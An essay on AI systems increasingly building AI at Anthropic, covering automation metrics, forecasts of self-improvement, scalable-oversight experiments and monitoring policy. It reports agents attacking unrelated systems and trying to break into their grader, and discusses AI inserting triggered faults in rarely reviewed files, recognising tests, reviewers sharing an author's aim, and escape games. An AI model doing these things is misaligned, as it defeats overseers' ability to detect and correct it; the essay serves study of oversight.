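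The share of lines written by AI also doesn't show who decided what to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure this. By its measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude examined how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

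The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working without people. At the level just below the top, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached the top level, so people still oversaw the 26%, at least nominally. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work measured. Claude also rated its own role in the work, and it is hard to say which way that would bias the result.

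Outside scrutiny has been limited. In an 11-week study, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

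Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic has released more than most companies, but outsiders cannot tell from its figures how much of the code that trains, tests or secures Claude has been carefully read by a person.

### Clark's forecast

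Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of *When AI builds itself*, argued in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026 that AI development may soon not need people at all. He gave at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027.

He argues that AI research mostly consists of taking a system that works, making it larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and repeating. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), are rare. He concludes that a system with strong engineering skills and little originality could keep improving AI, though more slowly than one that also had new ideas.

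Clark then collects evidence that AI has most of the engineering skills. On a test of reproducing the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a test of speeding up the program that trains a small language model, Claude's average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Agents did less well at improving raw models through further training. The best scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions human teams had made.

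A program can score all of these tests, so they are better evidence that AI can do engineering than that it can choose what to research. Clark accepts this, which is why he doesn't expect full automation sooner. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the evidence that it can be original is stronger than it was in May. However, a mathematician can reject a bad proof much faster than a laboratory can reject a bad research programme.

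Anthropic tested research judgment more directly. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred the suggestion from the best model as of April 2026 to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An agent like this could improve some bad decisions, but it would worsen many good ones unless someone could tell which were which.

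Clark's main worry about success is that small failures would build up. If a method for making models behave as intended works 99.9% of the time, the chance that it has worked every time is 95.1% after 50 generations of models and 60.6% after 500. This calculation assumes that nobody repairs failures, which is partly what review is for. If each generation has a 5% chance of a serious fault and reviewers catch 80% of those faults, a fault gets through in 1% of generations, and the chance that none gets through in ten generations is about 90%. But reviewers might not keep catching 80%, because the next generation of reviewers comes out of the same process.

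### Errors and unwanted aims

The faults discussed so far happen when an agent misunderstands a task or overlooks something. Training can also produce an agent that pursues an aim nobody wanted, and that agent may still do its assigned work very well.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked to, a large group of agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The attack on the grader is especially relevant because graders are part of the code that builds AI.

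Low revert rates are some evidence that agents make few errors, since errors tend to cause trouble even when no one is looking for them, and engineers then revert the change. But an agent with an unwanted aim could write a fault that does nothing until a particular condition occurs, and put it in a file that reviewers rarely open. It could do honest work on every other change, which would improve the team's record.

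Suppose a team merges 10,000 changes in a month and reverts 300 of them, or 3%. If one more change contains a deliberate fault that nobody notices, the team still reverts 300. If somebody finds the fault and reverts the change, the rate rises to about 3.01%. Either way, the rate barely reflects the most harmful change of the month. The falling revert rate at Claude Code therefore can't rule out that Claude inserts deliberate faults, though it gives no reason to suspect that Claude does.

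Tests have a related weakness. They show how an agent behaves when it is being tested, and Clark notes that AI systems can already often tell when they are. A second reviewer may also help less with deliberate faults than with errors. If the reviewer had the same training as the author, it might share the author's aim and approve a fault that it was able to find.

### When a weaker model checks a stronger one

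One answer is to have an older model that people already trust check a newer one. The older model is less likely to share a new unwanted aim, but it is also usually less capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how much the difference in capability matters in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025).

They set up four games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. Many language models played both roles against each other. From the results, the researchers gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess:

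Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard wins half the time against an equally rated Houdini and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In most of the games, the Guard's rating, the Houdini's rating or both rose roughly in a straight line with general ability.

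They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
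| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right in half the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one. Stages make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance of success each have only a 51% chance overall. In the code game, two stages worked best for some capability gaps, but a single stage worked best for large ones.

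In that game, a Houdini took a short Python program from a programming contest and added a fault. It won if the program still passed its original tests, gave a wrong answer to an input the Houdini had chosen, and didn't look suspicious to the Guard. As models' general ability rose, they improved faster as Houdinis than as Guards, so the estimate falls as the gap grows.

The reason for this improvement makes the 10% less alarming. Stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to fool the Guard. That advantage should run out once models almost always write working code, as current ones do for programs this small. The 10% comes from extending the fitted lines, whereas in the games themselves even the strongest Houdinis hardly ever beat the weakest Guards more than half the time.

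Other limits point the opposite way. Engels and colleagues say that many of the faults would have been obvious to a person, and that real attacks can spread across several files. A reviewer at an AI company would face a far larger codebase. The models also date from 2025 or earlier and were only playing a role assigned by a prompt. The study better supports the claim that a trusted but weaker reviewer may not be enough than any estimate of how often one would fail today.

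If a company instead uses its newest model as the reviewer, the reviewer is as capable as the model that wrote the code, but the company loses its reason for trusting the reviewer. A similarly capable model from another company might avoid both problems, but the first company would have to show its most secret code to a competitor's model.

### Keeping people in control

One policy response is to slow the process and keep people in charge of it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. The laws would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and slow the most advanced development generally, but Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

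Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" on AI, a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted 14, which it may extend. Amodei says models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could soon.

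In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks development has to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough once rapid self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days to that process, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The commitment also covers only the newest model, so older ones could keep helping to build its successor.

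Engels and colleagues give a formula that shows what a wait can and can't do. If each generation has a probability *p* of a permanent loss of control, and generations are a time τ apart, then:

chance of still having control after time *t* = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

With an invented *p* of 5%, the chance falls to half after about 13.5 generations, which takes 3.4 years if a new generation comes every three months. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation by the full 90 days, it would take 6.7 years, and with a 14-day wait it would take 3.9, but the number of generations would stay the same. To lower *p*, people have to use the extra time to find and fix problems. Anthropic says that delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

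In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the British Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham calls more broadly on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI systems. The first of his four proposed guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Britain's AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

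Both proposals seem to require, at a minimum, that somebody understands the code for the graders, safety tests, monitoring and permissions, though neither says that a person must read every change. People can't step in when they don't understand what they are looking at, as Bainbridge pointed out about plant operators. An AI company could give this code named human owners, as the Claude Code team does for the most critical parts of its product. This would slow some work down, which Amodei would count as a benefit.

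### Relying on better automated checks

The other response is based on the volume of code. Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to its codebase. When the company examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would have been an improvement, but the other two thirds would still have reached users.

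Agents may also help to invent better checks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

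Reviewing code is only part of this approach, because an agent can do harm without changing any code. IT之家 reports that Anthropic runs a monitor that checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The roughly 50 with the highest priority go to a person.

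No human team could check a billion decisions, so human control of this work requires some automated screening. People can still decide what the monitors look for and who may change them. Automated checks are easier to justify for catching errors than for detecting unwanted aims, because engineers eventually learn about many of the errors that were missed and can improve the checks.

Whether reviewers catch unwanted aims depends largely on how the system picks those 50 transcripts. If an AI model ranks them and has the same weakness as the agents it watches, the most important transcript may never reach a person. Anthropic could also have a different company's model rank the transcripts, and have people read a random sample of those neither model flagged. But that sample would probably not include the one transcript in a hundred thousand in which an agent had tampered with a grader.
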